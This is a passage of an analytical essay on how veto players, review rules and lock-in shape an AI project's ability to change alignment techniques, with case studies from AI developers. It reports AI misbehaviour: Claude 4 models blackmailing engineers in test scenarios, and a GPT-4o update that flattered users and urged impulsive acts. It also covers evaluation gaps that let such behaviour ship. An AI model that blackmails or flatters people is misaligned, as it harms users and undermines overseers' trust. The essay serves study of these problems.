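# How governance structure affects an AI project's ability to change alignment techniques midway

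## Alignment techniques and the steps in changing one

An alignment technique is a method developers use, in training or in operation, to make an AI system behave as they intend. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, choose many of their techniques early. The work that follows takes weeks or months, during which researchers keep publishing new methods. Whether a project can adopt a better one partway through depends partly on engineering, because only some methods can be added late, and partly on governance, meaning how authority is distributed inside and around the project.

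Alignment techniques include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In training on written principles, developers write down how the model should behave and use the text to produce or grade training examples. Anthropic has a 20,000-word constitution for its Claude models, and Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss on the podcast *Scaling Laws* how the company uses it. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason explicitly about its rules before it answers. While a model is in use, a filter, often a separate classifier model, can check requests and answers and block the harmful ones without changing the main model.

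### Where a technique enters

Training runs in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict text from a very large corpus. This produces a "base model" that can continue a document but is not yet an assistant. Midtraining briefly continues this training on selected text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, first through example conversations and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The system is then deployed for people to use, and the developer can still add filters, monitoring or limits on access.

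*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the cost of training an open model by days, whereas developers often give a single dollar figure. The model has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). About 56 days passed from the start of training to the model's evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. The base model took 47 days, including a day and a half of midtraining, and post-training took nine. At the team's assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, 47 days of the cluster would cost about $2.3 million and nine days about $440,000. The team was following a settled recipe, and the count excludes research detours.

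How much a change sets a project back depends on how much finished work has to be discarded. A new filter requires discarding none. A new post-training method means redoing some part of the nine days, and a method that has to shape pretraining from its first day means starting the project over.

Alignment pretraining seems to require a project to restart training from the beginning. Developers add documents in which AI systems behave well to the training text, on the theory that a model forms expectations about how AIs behave from the descriptions of them in that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, at about 20,000 processor-hours a run, and varied the text about AI. When documents showing good behavior made up about 1% of the corpus, the share of test questions on which the base model chose the misaligned action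 fell from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt telling both models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents still chose the misaligned action less often, on 9% of questions compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

A project that learned of this on day 40 of pretraining could still add the documents late. Tice and colleagues found that this gave most of the benefit, at least at this model size and on questions with two options. A model that got the documents only in the last 1% of base training chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model that got them throughout.

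Adding safety data late in pretraining may have a somewhat different effect from adding it early, not just a weaker one. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced a related set of safety data into 1.7-billion-parameter models from the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%. Under ordinary text generation, the later starts often gave the safest models. With a generation procedure that drops continuations likely to lead to a harm marker, starting from the beginning worked best. A project that adds such data late therefore has to measure the effect.

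How easily a method can be added to training already influences which methods developers consider. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), the researchers chose midtraining because they thought it was easier to de-risk than pretraining, and so more likely to be adopted, though they acknowledged that earlier interventions might last better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, favours "anytime" methods, meaning ones that fit the existing training process, so that the company can adopt them quickly if powerful systems arrive soon. This is sensible, but it favours late-stage methods whether or not they work best.

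### Replacing a method and adding one beside it

A midstream switch is a change of alignment technique in a project's main system after the project has committed to one and begun work. The project can either replace the old technique or keep it and add the new one.

Adding a technique looks easier to agree on than replacing one, since nobody has to give up their method or prove that the old one was useless. Additions can also work well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded when Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios. The team added several new kinds of training data to the existing reinforcement learning and found that the gains were cumulative, though they say the new methods do not replace good reinforcement learning. Another team at Anthropic trained models on documents about the models' written principles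 before the usual alignment fine-tuning. The combination beat fine-tuning alone at every data size tested, and also beat a version of deliberative alignment.

Adding a technique to those already in use may protect less than it seems to, because methods can share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares techniques by the conditions under which they fail and concludes that many may fail together. The techniques that avoid the common failures tend to carry a high "safety tax", meaning worse performance or extra effort, which the paper predicts private laboratories will refuse to accept.

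The other reason is that what remains of the old method can cancel the effect of the new one. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews either by a fair-allocation charter or by price. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about charter-following dispatchers, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured price, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the two models still endorsed the charter at about the same rate. The setting is artificial and most conditions had a single training run, but a project that adds a midtraining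 method and leaves its old post-training data unchanged could lose the benefit, and chat tests would not reveal the loss.

### What counts as validation

From here on, a technique is "validated" when it is supported by tests that the project's decision-makers accept as sufficient for use. The standard therefore depends partly on the decision-makers. They might accept a good benchmark score, or they might want a test that the method's designers never trained against, an attack by a separate red team (people whose job is to make the safeguards fail), or a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe). They could also wait for outsiders to confirm the result, but at present that would take a long time. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot review of ten alignment papers, none of which had independent verification.

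A low bar for adopting a technique lets bad methods through. Kutasov and colleagues describe an example from a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios that resembled the blackmail test. It still misbehaved much more often in situations far from that training than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training.

Researchers usually develop methods on small models because the experiments cost less to run, but the results may not carry over to larger models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weak model's supervision. Their best method recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses on a small open model, but gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training.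 OpenAI saw something similar when it tried the Tice documents on a model the size of its o4-mini. The effect mostly faded after reasoning training, and models with and without the documents scored about the same on realistic agent tasks. A small model can also fail to show an effect that appears in larger ones. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining changed their larger models but had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose they tried, so a project that had piloted the method only on the small model would have dropped it.

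By contrast, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had found fixes for ten alignment failures, and that the methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used to develop them. Kutasov and colleagues also found that their gains persisted through reinforcement learning. These results conflict with OpenAI's less than they seem to, because Kutasov's team used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI's was aimed at mathematics and coding and included no safety training. The August study did not test whether its gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the condition under which OpenAI's gains faded. Decision-makers therefore have a good reason to insist on a fresh test on the main model, which takes time.

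### The four steps of adoption lag

Adoption lag is the time from a method's validation to its use in the project's main system. A method counts as validated once results exist that the decision-makers would accept, even if none of them has read those results yet. Adoption then takes four steps: noticing the method, deciding to use it, implementing it, and testing it again on the main system. Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar routine at Anthropic. Staff trace the cause of a failure, run experiments, iterate until a fix works on a held-out test, then apply it to a large run and monitor the outcome. The description doesn't include how long the steps take or who approves the large run.

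This timeline is invented except for the training times, which come from Olmo 3. On day 0, an outside group publishes a new post-training method. Under a slow governance structure, nobody is assigned to read outside work, and a researcher happens to raise the method on day 20. Three committees then review it in turn, for 15 days each. Under a fast one, one person watches for new methods and one committee decides. In both cases, engineers need six days to prepare data and nine to repeat post-training.

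| Step (invented example) | Slow arrangement, days | Fast arrangement, days |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 20 | 5 |
| Deciding | 45 | 10 |
| Implementing | 15 | 15 |
| Testing again | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

Better governance halves the lag here, but it could not reduce the lag below 35 days even if noticing and deciding were instantaneous. If the method had to enter at the start of pretraining, implementing it would take 62 days (six for data and 56 for the whole run), and the total lag would be 147 days under the slow arrangement and 97 under the fast one. The fast arrangement would still save 50 days, but that is only about a third of the lag, so authority matters proportionally more for methods that enter late.

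Governance structure will matter more if the technical steps get faster, and there are signs that this is happening. In the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Sonnet's work closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. If similar progress cut implementing and testing in the invented project from 35 days to 10, the slow arrangement would take 75 days, 65 of them spent on noticing and deciding.

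Governance also has some effect on the other steps. A project can reserve processors so that they are available once a change is approved, or fund a second method before anyone needs it. It can also order the second round of tests skipped, which saves time but removes the protection against methods that fail at full size. The 45 days of review can be useful too. If a committee asks for evidence from a larger model and therefore rejects a method like the one that failed on Sonnet 4, it saves the engineers' time and may prevent a worse model.

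### What governance structure covers, and how little anyone has measured

Governance structure here means who may propose a change of technique, who must agree to it (political scientists call them veto players), who holds the evidence, and who bears the burden of the change. Published arrangements cover only part of this. Under OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for deployment, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee has oversight. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged OpenAI to end leadership's power to override that group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. Outsiders can't tell from either document who would have to approve a new training method. On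 evidence, Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two don't share blind spots. The burden includes the safety tax as well as the use of processors, and the tax may fall on a team other than the one that wants the method.

Almost no research directly examines how governance structure affects the speed of changing alignment techniques. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators, but none measures how long a company takes to adopt a validated method. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' published safety policies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examines 1,178 papers, but defines governance research as technical and applied work on safety and reliability, which leaves out the question of who decides. The closest work may be *To Build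 or Not to Build?* (2026), which lists executive sponsorship and changing priorities among the organisational factors that shape whether developers abandon AI systems. However, it doesn't cover changes to how a project makes a system safe.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes a lack of evidence on how to encourage the adoption of mitigations effectively. No study appears to have compared how long AI projects with different governance structures take to adopt available methods, and the companies publish too few dates for an outsider to do it well. Older fields offer more evidence. Weapons laboratories, reactor builders, medical regulators and cryptographic standards bodies have all had to change a method after committing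 to it, and in many cases the dates and the decision-makers are on record.

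## Why some organisations change course easily and others do not

Legislatures leave a public record of what they changed and who had to agree, so political scientists have been able to closely study how they decide on changes. Their most general account is veto-player theory, which George Tsebelis introduced in the 1990s to compare different kinds of government. The theory treats every decision as a departure from the status quo, which is whatever stays in force if nobody agrees on a change. In an AI project, the status quo is the alignment technique already in use.

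A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed for a change, and political systems differ in how many they have. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) contrasts Greece, where a new law needs only a vote of parliament, with the United States, where it needs the House, the Senate and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers if the president objects. The winset is the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Nothing can change if the winset is empty, but if it is large, some change is likely to pass even when particular options are ruled out. Tsebelis therefore uses the size of the winset to measure how easily a system can change.

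### A worked example

Suppose a project places alignment techniques on a line according to how much protection they give. Stronger methods need more processors and reduce the model's performance more, so people disagree about how much protection to choose. The current method sits at 0. Each person has an ideal point and accepts any method nearer to it than the current one. The product head, whose ideal point is 3, therefore accepts any method between 0 and 6.

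| Actor | Ideal point | Accepts, if the current method is at 0 | Accepts, if it is at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research head | 8 | 0 to 16 | −10 to 26 |
| Board | 6 | 0 to 12 | −10 to 22 |
| Product head | 3 | 0 to 6 | −10 to 16 |
| Safety committee | 7 | 0 to 14 | −10 to 24 |
| Finance head | −1 | −2 to 0 | −10 to 8 |

If only the research head, the board and the product head have vetoes, the winset runs from 0 to 6. All three want a stronger method, but they may not get one, because researchers validate only particular methods. If the only new one available is at 7, the product head prefers to stay at 0.

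Giving the safety committee a veto changes nothing, because it already accepts everything between 0 and 6. Tsebelis calls this absorption: a new veto player whose ideal point lies between those of existing ones has no effect on the winset. Giving a veto to the finance head, who thinks the current method already costs slightly too much, empties the winset. The number of signatures on an approval form is therefore a poor guide to how hard a change will be. A fifth signatory who thinks like the other four adds delay but doesn't rule out any method they would have accepted.

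Suppose tests show that the current method protects far less than everyone believed, and its true position is −10. Even the finance head then wants something better, and the winset with all five veto players runs from −10 to 8, although nobody has changed their preferences or lost a veto. Tsebelis similarly argues that when a government's veto players span the political spectrum, change is impossible unless the status quo has become so outdated that they all want to move in the same direction.

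This only works if the finance head trusts the test results. A finance head who still places the current method at 0 will keep blocking every alternative, so a dispute about whether a result is valid can prevent a change just as a dispute about goals can. That is a reason to agree in advance on which tests will count.

### Divided committees and high thresholds

Change also depends on what happens inside each veto player, since many are committees. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, found that the potential for change falls as veto players become more numerous, as their positions grow further apart, or as the members of each agree more closely. Division within a committee that votes by majority can make change easier because the committee can form several different majorities, and a proposal that fails with one may pass with another.

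A majority-rule body can have more room to change course than a single decision-maker at its centre, but only when at least two issues are involved. With one issue, the middle member decides, however far apart the others are. With two, Tsebelis places the winset (the options a majority prefers to the status quo) inside a circle of radius *d* + 2*r*, where *d* is the distance from the status quo to the body's centre and *r* is the radius of a central circle called the yolk. The yolk is usually small and tends to shrink as the number of voters with distinct positions grows, so the extra room is negligible in a parliament of hundreds but could matter in a committee of five.

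Requiring more than a simple majority reverses the effect of cohesion. Suppose the board in the example has three members. If their ideal points are 5, 6 and 7, the board accepts methods from 0 to 12 by majority and from 0 to 10 by unanimity. If their ideal points are 2, 6 and 10, the majority range is the same, but the unanimity range shrinks to 0 to 4 because the most reluctant member rejects anything higher. A project that wants decisions to be both unanimous and quick should therefore choose its board members carefully.

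Thresholds can also rise without anyone intending it. The European Parliament sometimes needs votes from half its total membership, counting absent members, to amend a law. Tsebelis calculates that if a quarter of the members are absent, an amendment needs two-thirds of those present, and if a third are absent, it needs three-quarters. A member who votes against everything has a similar effect, since the whole majority must come from the others. A review committee with the same rule would be harder to persuade when some of its members were away.

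### Who makes the proposal

The winset contains the outcomes that could pass, and there may be many. *Veto Players* (2013), a textbook chapter on the theory, explains that predicting which one will occur requires knowing who proposes and who reacts. The agenda setter chooses the proposal that the others accept or reject, and so can pick the outcome in the winset they like best.

If the current method is at 0 and the original three veto players remain, a research head who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer will propose something just under 6, which the product head barely prefers to 0. If the product head makes the offer instead, the result is 3, a method roughly half as strong, even though the same people hold the same vetoes. The choice of proposer matters even more after the current method turns out to sit at −10. With all five holding vetoes, the research head would then get a method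 just under 8, while the finance head would get one at −1.

The power to draft a proposal that others then accept or reject doesn't always follow formal rank. Tsebelis argues that in presidential systems the legislature usually has more control over lawmaking than the president, because it writes the bill and the president can only accept or veto it. In a company, executives often draft a policy that the board then approves, as at Anthropic. The staff who write the training plan may influence the choice of technique more than the people who sign it.

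Agenda setters lose power as the number of veto players rises, according to Michael Munger, who reviewed Tsebelis's later book for the Independent Institute. He adds that they can preserve an outcome near the centre more easily than they can make a radical change. He also complains that Tsebelis did not credit the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, who had worked out a model of agenda setting in the late 1970s.

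### Does the theory fit real governments?

*Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis, 1999) tested the theory on labour laws about working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments produced fewer significant laws when their parties were further apart ideologically. But the sample contained only 75 such laws, and later tests by other researchers gave mixed results.

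In *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) compiled a much larger set of about 5,600 reforms that 13 countries made over 20 years. Across all types of government, the distance between the coalition parties had no detectable effect on the number of reforms. But in minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left, the predicted number fell from about 21 a year when the parties were closest together to about 14 when they were furthest apart.

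The likely explanation is that the researchers could identify the real veto players only in those cabinets. A coalition with seats to spare can outvote one of its own parties, and a minority government needs votes from an opposition party that the count of veto players leaves out. Anyone who tried to predict an AI company's behaviour from its organisation chart would face the same problem. A committee is not a veto player if the chief executive can ignore its objections, while an engineer might be one if nobody can replace them.

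Angelova and colleagues also found that governments made about 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank. This fits the worked example, in which the winset was empty until the current method failed. New governments also made more reforms when their positions were far from those of their predecessors. So changing who holds the vetoes can matter as much as changing how many people hold them.

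Until the mid-1980s, the European Union's Council of Ministers took decisions by unanimity in practice, which made every national government a veto player. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, introduced qualified-majority voting, under which a large enough majority can outvote the rest. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and the single market was complete within five years. The new voting rule may not explain all of this, because the governments gave up their vetoes partly in order to build a single market. Their preferences had already changed, so nobody can tell how much they would have passed under unanimity.

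If distance between veto players matters, the United States should pass fewer important laws when the parties divide control of the presidency and the two chambers of Congress. But the political scientist David Mayhew found no significant difference in the number of important laws between those periods and periods when one party held all three. Tsebelis replies that the comparison is misleading because of the filibuster, which lets senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. Since 1975, ending debate has taken 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can stop a bill. The minority party has nearly always had that many, so important laws need support from both parties even when one party holds all three.

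The reply is persuasive up to a point, but Tsebelis made it after seeing the result, and much of Mayhew's evidence comes from before 1975, when the Senate had a different threshold. A theory's defenders may always be able to find another hidden veto when its predictions fail. The safer conclusion is that an AI project should look for unwritten vetoes before relying on a formal rule.

### When blocking is useful, and who decides when nothing passes

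A system that changes easily can also abandon something good. Tsebelis argues that whether stability is desirable depends on what one thinks of the status quo. Research on budget deficits found that countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing pattern, whether that was high deficits, as in Italy, or low ones, as in Switzerland. A project with few veto players could adopt a better safety method quickly, but could also drop it quickly when a product deadline approached.

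Munger argues more strongly for the power to block decisions. In seventeenth-century Poland, any noble in the parliament could end its session and void everything it had done. Munger doubts that a weak government is the worst fate, though many people think this power ruined the country, and he values the American system because it is hard to move. His argument has less force for an AI project, because the project keeps training its model with the old technique when a change is blocked, whereas citizens may still be free to act for themselves when their government is blocked.

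When legislators can't agree on a new law, decisions also tend to shift to judges and officials, because the legislators can't overrule an unexpected interpretation of the old law. Tsebelis uses this to explain why the US Supreme Court, rather than Congress, made the decisive moves on school desegregation, and why the European Court of Justice did so much to integrate Europe while the Council needed unanimity. Other researchers found that the European court became less active after qualified-majority voting arrived, and that Germany's central bank grew more independent when different majorities controlled the two chambers of parliament.

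If AI projects work the same way, a deadlocked leadership would leave the real choices to the people who carry out the training. They might change the mix of training examples, or how strictly a grader applies the written principles, while the official technique stays the same. This could let better methods in, but it could also mean that nobody responsible for the model knows how its developers trained it.

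Tsebelis warns designers against seeking stability and change from the same institution at the same time, but suggests that they can divide up the decisions. The United States generally requires three veto players to agree to a law, but leaves monetary policy to one independent agency. A project might similarly have one procedure for adding safeguards and another for removing them. Whether that is wise depends on how often the reviewers are wrong, which veto-player theory leaves out.

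### Reviewers who make mistakes

The people who review an alignment technique may all want the same thing but misjudge whether the technique provides it, whereas veto players in the theory know what they want and disagree about it. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modelled this problem of misjudgement in the 1980s. In their model, each reviewer is a screen that a proposal can pass or fail, and the organisation's rule determines how many screens a proposal must pass. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), they weigh the losses from rejecting good projects against the losses from accepting bad ones, and the benefit of more reviews against their expense.

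Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of good methods and 30% of bad ones. If two reviewers judge independently and both must approve, a good method passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a bad one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If one approval is enough, a method fails only when both reject it, so a good one passes with probability 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96 and a bad one with probability 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.51.

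| Rule | Good methods approved | Bad methods approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two can approve | 96% | 51% |
| All of three must approve | 51% | 3% |

The last row matches the slow arrangement in the earlier invented timeline, where three committees reviewed a method in turn, taking 45 days in total. If those committees were as accurate as these reviewers, they would also reject about half of all good methods.

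*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) was the first large test of the model, covering 609 mutual funds and more than 150,000 decisions to buy a stock. In some funds the managers had to agree on a purchase, and in others any one of them could make it. As the model predicts, funds that required agreement bought fewer bad stocks but missed more good ones. Funds where one manager could act alone bought roughly 30% to 50% more stocks. Funds with several managers held about as many stocks on average as funds with one, so comparing funds only by their number of managers would have hidden this difference. Only 52 of the funds let any manager act alone, and Csaszar could not compare the same fund under both rules. Still, stock returns are so random that finding any effect of structure on them is striking.

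### Easy to add, hard to remove

These numbers help evaluate a rule that sounds attractive for AI safety: either of two reviewers can approve a new safeguard, but both must agree to remove one. Suppose staff propose 100 safeguards, half of them good. Under this rule, the project would adopt 48 good ones and 25 or 26 bad ones. If both reviewers had to approve each safeguard, it would adopt 32 good ones and four or five bad ones. Letting either reviewer approve therefore adds 16 good safeguards and 21 bad ones, which is worthwhile if the harm from a bad safeguard is less than about three-quarters of the benefit from a good one. A redundant filter that slows the model slightly would meet that condition.

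The result changes if most proposals are bad. If only 10 of 100 proposed safeguards are good, the easy rule admits about three more good safeguards and 38 more bad ones, so it is worth using only if the harm from a bad one is less than about a twelfth of the benefit from a good one. Projects that test many ideas on small models may have mostly bad proposals, because methods that work on small models can fail on larger ones. Automated researchers could make this more common by producing far more candidates than people do.

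The strict rule for removal then has to eliminate the bad safeguards that were adopted. Suppose that the reviewers reconsider every safeguard once, and treat removing a bad safeguard as they would approving a good proposal. If half the original proposals were good, they would remove 64% of the bad safeguards and 9% of the good ones, leaving about 44 good and nine bad. That is much better than the 32 good safeguards the project would have adopted under a strict rule for additions. But it assumes that somebody proposes the removals, and if nobody does, all the bad safeguards stay. Anyone who removes a safeguard risks the blame if something later goes wrong, while the whole project shares the burden of keeping a useless one.

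The rule works badly for replacements, because replacing a technique means adding one and removing another. Even if the new method is good and the old one has become useless, separate votes would approve both changes only about 61% of the time (0.96 × 0.64). Otherwise, the project would most likely add the new method and keep the old one, which can cancel most of the benefit, as in the dispatcher experiment by Baines and colleagues. A project could avoid this by asking its reviewers for a single judgement on whether the model is safer after the whole switch.

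The rule also depends on the reviewers making independent errors. Two reviewers who trained together and read the same benchmark results will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, requiring both to agree lets through 19.5% of bad removals, more than twice the 9% it would let through if their errors were independent. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the second reviewer adds nothing and 30% get through. Asking the same pair to reconsider a safeguard they approved a year ago has a similar weakness, since they may repeat their original error.

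An approval rule may also affect how reviewers vote. *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, by Piezunka and Schilke, describes how the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson began to let any one member of its investment committee approve a deal because it worried that it was missing good start-ups. Members became much less willing to vote yes, and the change didn't have the effect the firm wanted. Piezunka and Schilke found the same tendency in an experiment where participants acted as partners in such a firm. People are more careful when their vote alone can commit the organisation than when others must agree.

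Reviewers could remove most of the difference between requiring one approval and requiring two by adjusting how strict they are. Suppose that reviewers who can approve alone become stricter, and each passes 60% of good methods and 15% of bad ones. At least one of two such reviewers would approve 84% of the good methods and 28% of the bad. If reviewers who must agree become laxer, and each passes 90% of good methods and 50% of bad ones, both would approve 81% of the good and 25% of the bad. The funds Csaszar studied suggest that the adjustment is not usually so complete, because their results still differed in the direction Sah and Stiglitz predicted.

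For removals, lax review is the bigger danger. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) uses a model of juries to show that a unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely. A juror's vote decides the verdict only when all the others vote to convict, and a juror who reasons this way may take their agreement as evidence of guilt and ignore private doubts. A reviewer who assumes that a colleague has checked a removal carefully could ignore doubts in the same way. One precaution is to have each reviewer write down a judgement, with reasons, before learning what the other thinks or which rule will apply.

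Some investors vary their approval rule by stage. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues report in *Catching outliers* that major venture capital firms let a single partner approve an early investment but use majority voting for later ones. The firms say they do this to catch outliers, companies with an obvious flaw that might still become huge successes. In slides discussing a study of a start-up accelerator, the economist Isaac Hacamo (2025) summarises a similar finding, that consensus picks better companies on average but a single champion may be better at spotting exceptional ones. An AI project could similarly let any senior researcher start a small trial of a new technique, but require wider agreement before the technique enters the main model. That seems better than making all additions easy, because a failed trial uses few resources and can't damage the finished system.

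### How a method can persist without a veto

An early choice can become harder to replace even when nobody has the power to block a change. Economists explain part of this by increasing returns, meaning that a technology improves as people use it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur showed how a series of sensible choices can then lead to a poor result.

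An example like Arthur's shows the mechanism. A project's current method scores 10 and gains one point for each month staff spend improving it. A new method scores 4 but would gain three points a month. If the project always works on whichever method scores higher today, it never improves the new one. After six months, the current method has reached 16 and the new one is still at 4, though the same effort would have taken the new one to 22. Each monthly decision looks correct, and the case for switching seems to weaken over time.

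AI projects get increasing returns from staying with one method, because engineers write data pipelines and tests for it and learn its faults. A new technique has to compete against all of that work. One remedy is to fund new techniques before they can outperform the current one, as Los Alamos did with an alternative bomb design before switching to it in 1944. The drawback is that some of the money goes to methods that never improve.

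History offers better evidence that technologies persist than that they are inferior to their rivals. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it had survived because typists had learned it and manufacturers kept supplying it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that there was little good evidence that its main rival, the Dvorak layout, was better. Dvorak's inventor had been involved in some of the favourable tests. Nuclear power is a stronger case. Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traced the dominance of light-water reactors to the US Navy's early choice of them for submarines, which gave them a lead in experience that other designs could not close. But nobody knows how well the other designs would have performed with the same investment. A project that never develops its second-choice method will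 have the same trouble finding out whether it chose wrongly.

Psychologists have studied a different cause, in which people keep investing in a failing choice because they made it themselves. Barry Staw called this escalation of commitment. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), he gave 240 business students the role of a manager dividing research money in an invented company. Some chose which of two divisions to support, while others learned that a previous manager had chosen. They all then saw the results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average, compared with a little over $9 million from students who had inherited the bad choice.

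An exercise with students and imaginary money might not carry over to real organisations, but some field studies have found similar effects. Staw and Ha Hoang (1995) found that professional basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early in the draft, even after accounting for how well they played. Early picks may have talent that the statistics miss. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber (1999) tested explanations of that kind and found that the effect remained but was weaker. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) found that California banks were more likely to recognise and write off bad loans after their senior managers had changed. Banks may replace managers because they already intend to deal with the losses, so the study can't prove that the new managers caused the write-offs.

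An AI project could reduce escalation by having someone other than the original sponsor decide whether to keep a technique, or by agreeing before work begins which test results would lead it to stop. Neither measure does much about increasing returns. A new head of training would have no personal stake in the old method, but would still find it at 16 and its rival at 4.

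## How AI companies have changed training methods

AI companies seldom explain how they decided to change a training method, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about three changes in 2025 to reconstruct part of what happened. In each case, the company disclosed the reason for the change and much of the evidence, but not the names of the people who approved it.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

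In April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was one of the main models behind it. OpenAI updated GPT-4o every few months by repeating its post-training with many small changes, which staff tested separately and then combined. The update it released on 24 and 25 April added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

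OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early explanation that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal favours a candid reply over a flattering one by 0.2 points, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.1. The candid reply still wins when staff test each change alone, but flattery wins by 0.1 when all three are combined. Adding a reward signal therefore partly replaces the older ones, which lose influence even though nobody decided to remove them.

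Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its own researchers were working on related problems and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had published tests for it in October 2023, 18 months earlier. OpenAI had to weigh these results against the testers' impressions, and it launched because the trial users liked the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

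OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery when the company released a model that flattered users. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals were so different from the ones it wanted. The weakness was in how a launch could be stopped. The results of some safety tests could block one, but those tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and the expert testers could only advise.

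OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night they edited the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring it was easier than adopting a new technique because the old model was still available and OpenAI already knew how it behaved. For a lasting fix, the company promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to revise how it used feedback in training, since it had given too much weight to short-term reactions, but it set no date.

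OpenAI also changed its rules for approving a launch. Problems such as deception, hallucination or an unsuitable personality can now block a release, even when the user trial looks good and the only evidence of a problem is people's impressions. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to the process, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Expert testers are therefore closer to having a veto, although OpenAI didn't say how many must object or who weighs their objections. The rule will sometimes delay an update with a better alignment technique, because testers may also find an improved model unfamiliar.

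### From refusals to safe completions

Until 2025, OpenAI trained ChatGPT's models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* why the company changed this for GPT-5. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the electrical details needed to set off a firework charge from a distance. It gave full calculations when the request read like an engineering problem but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. Many questions about biology and computer security have this problem, since a student and an attacker may ask the same thing.

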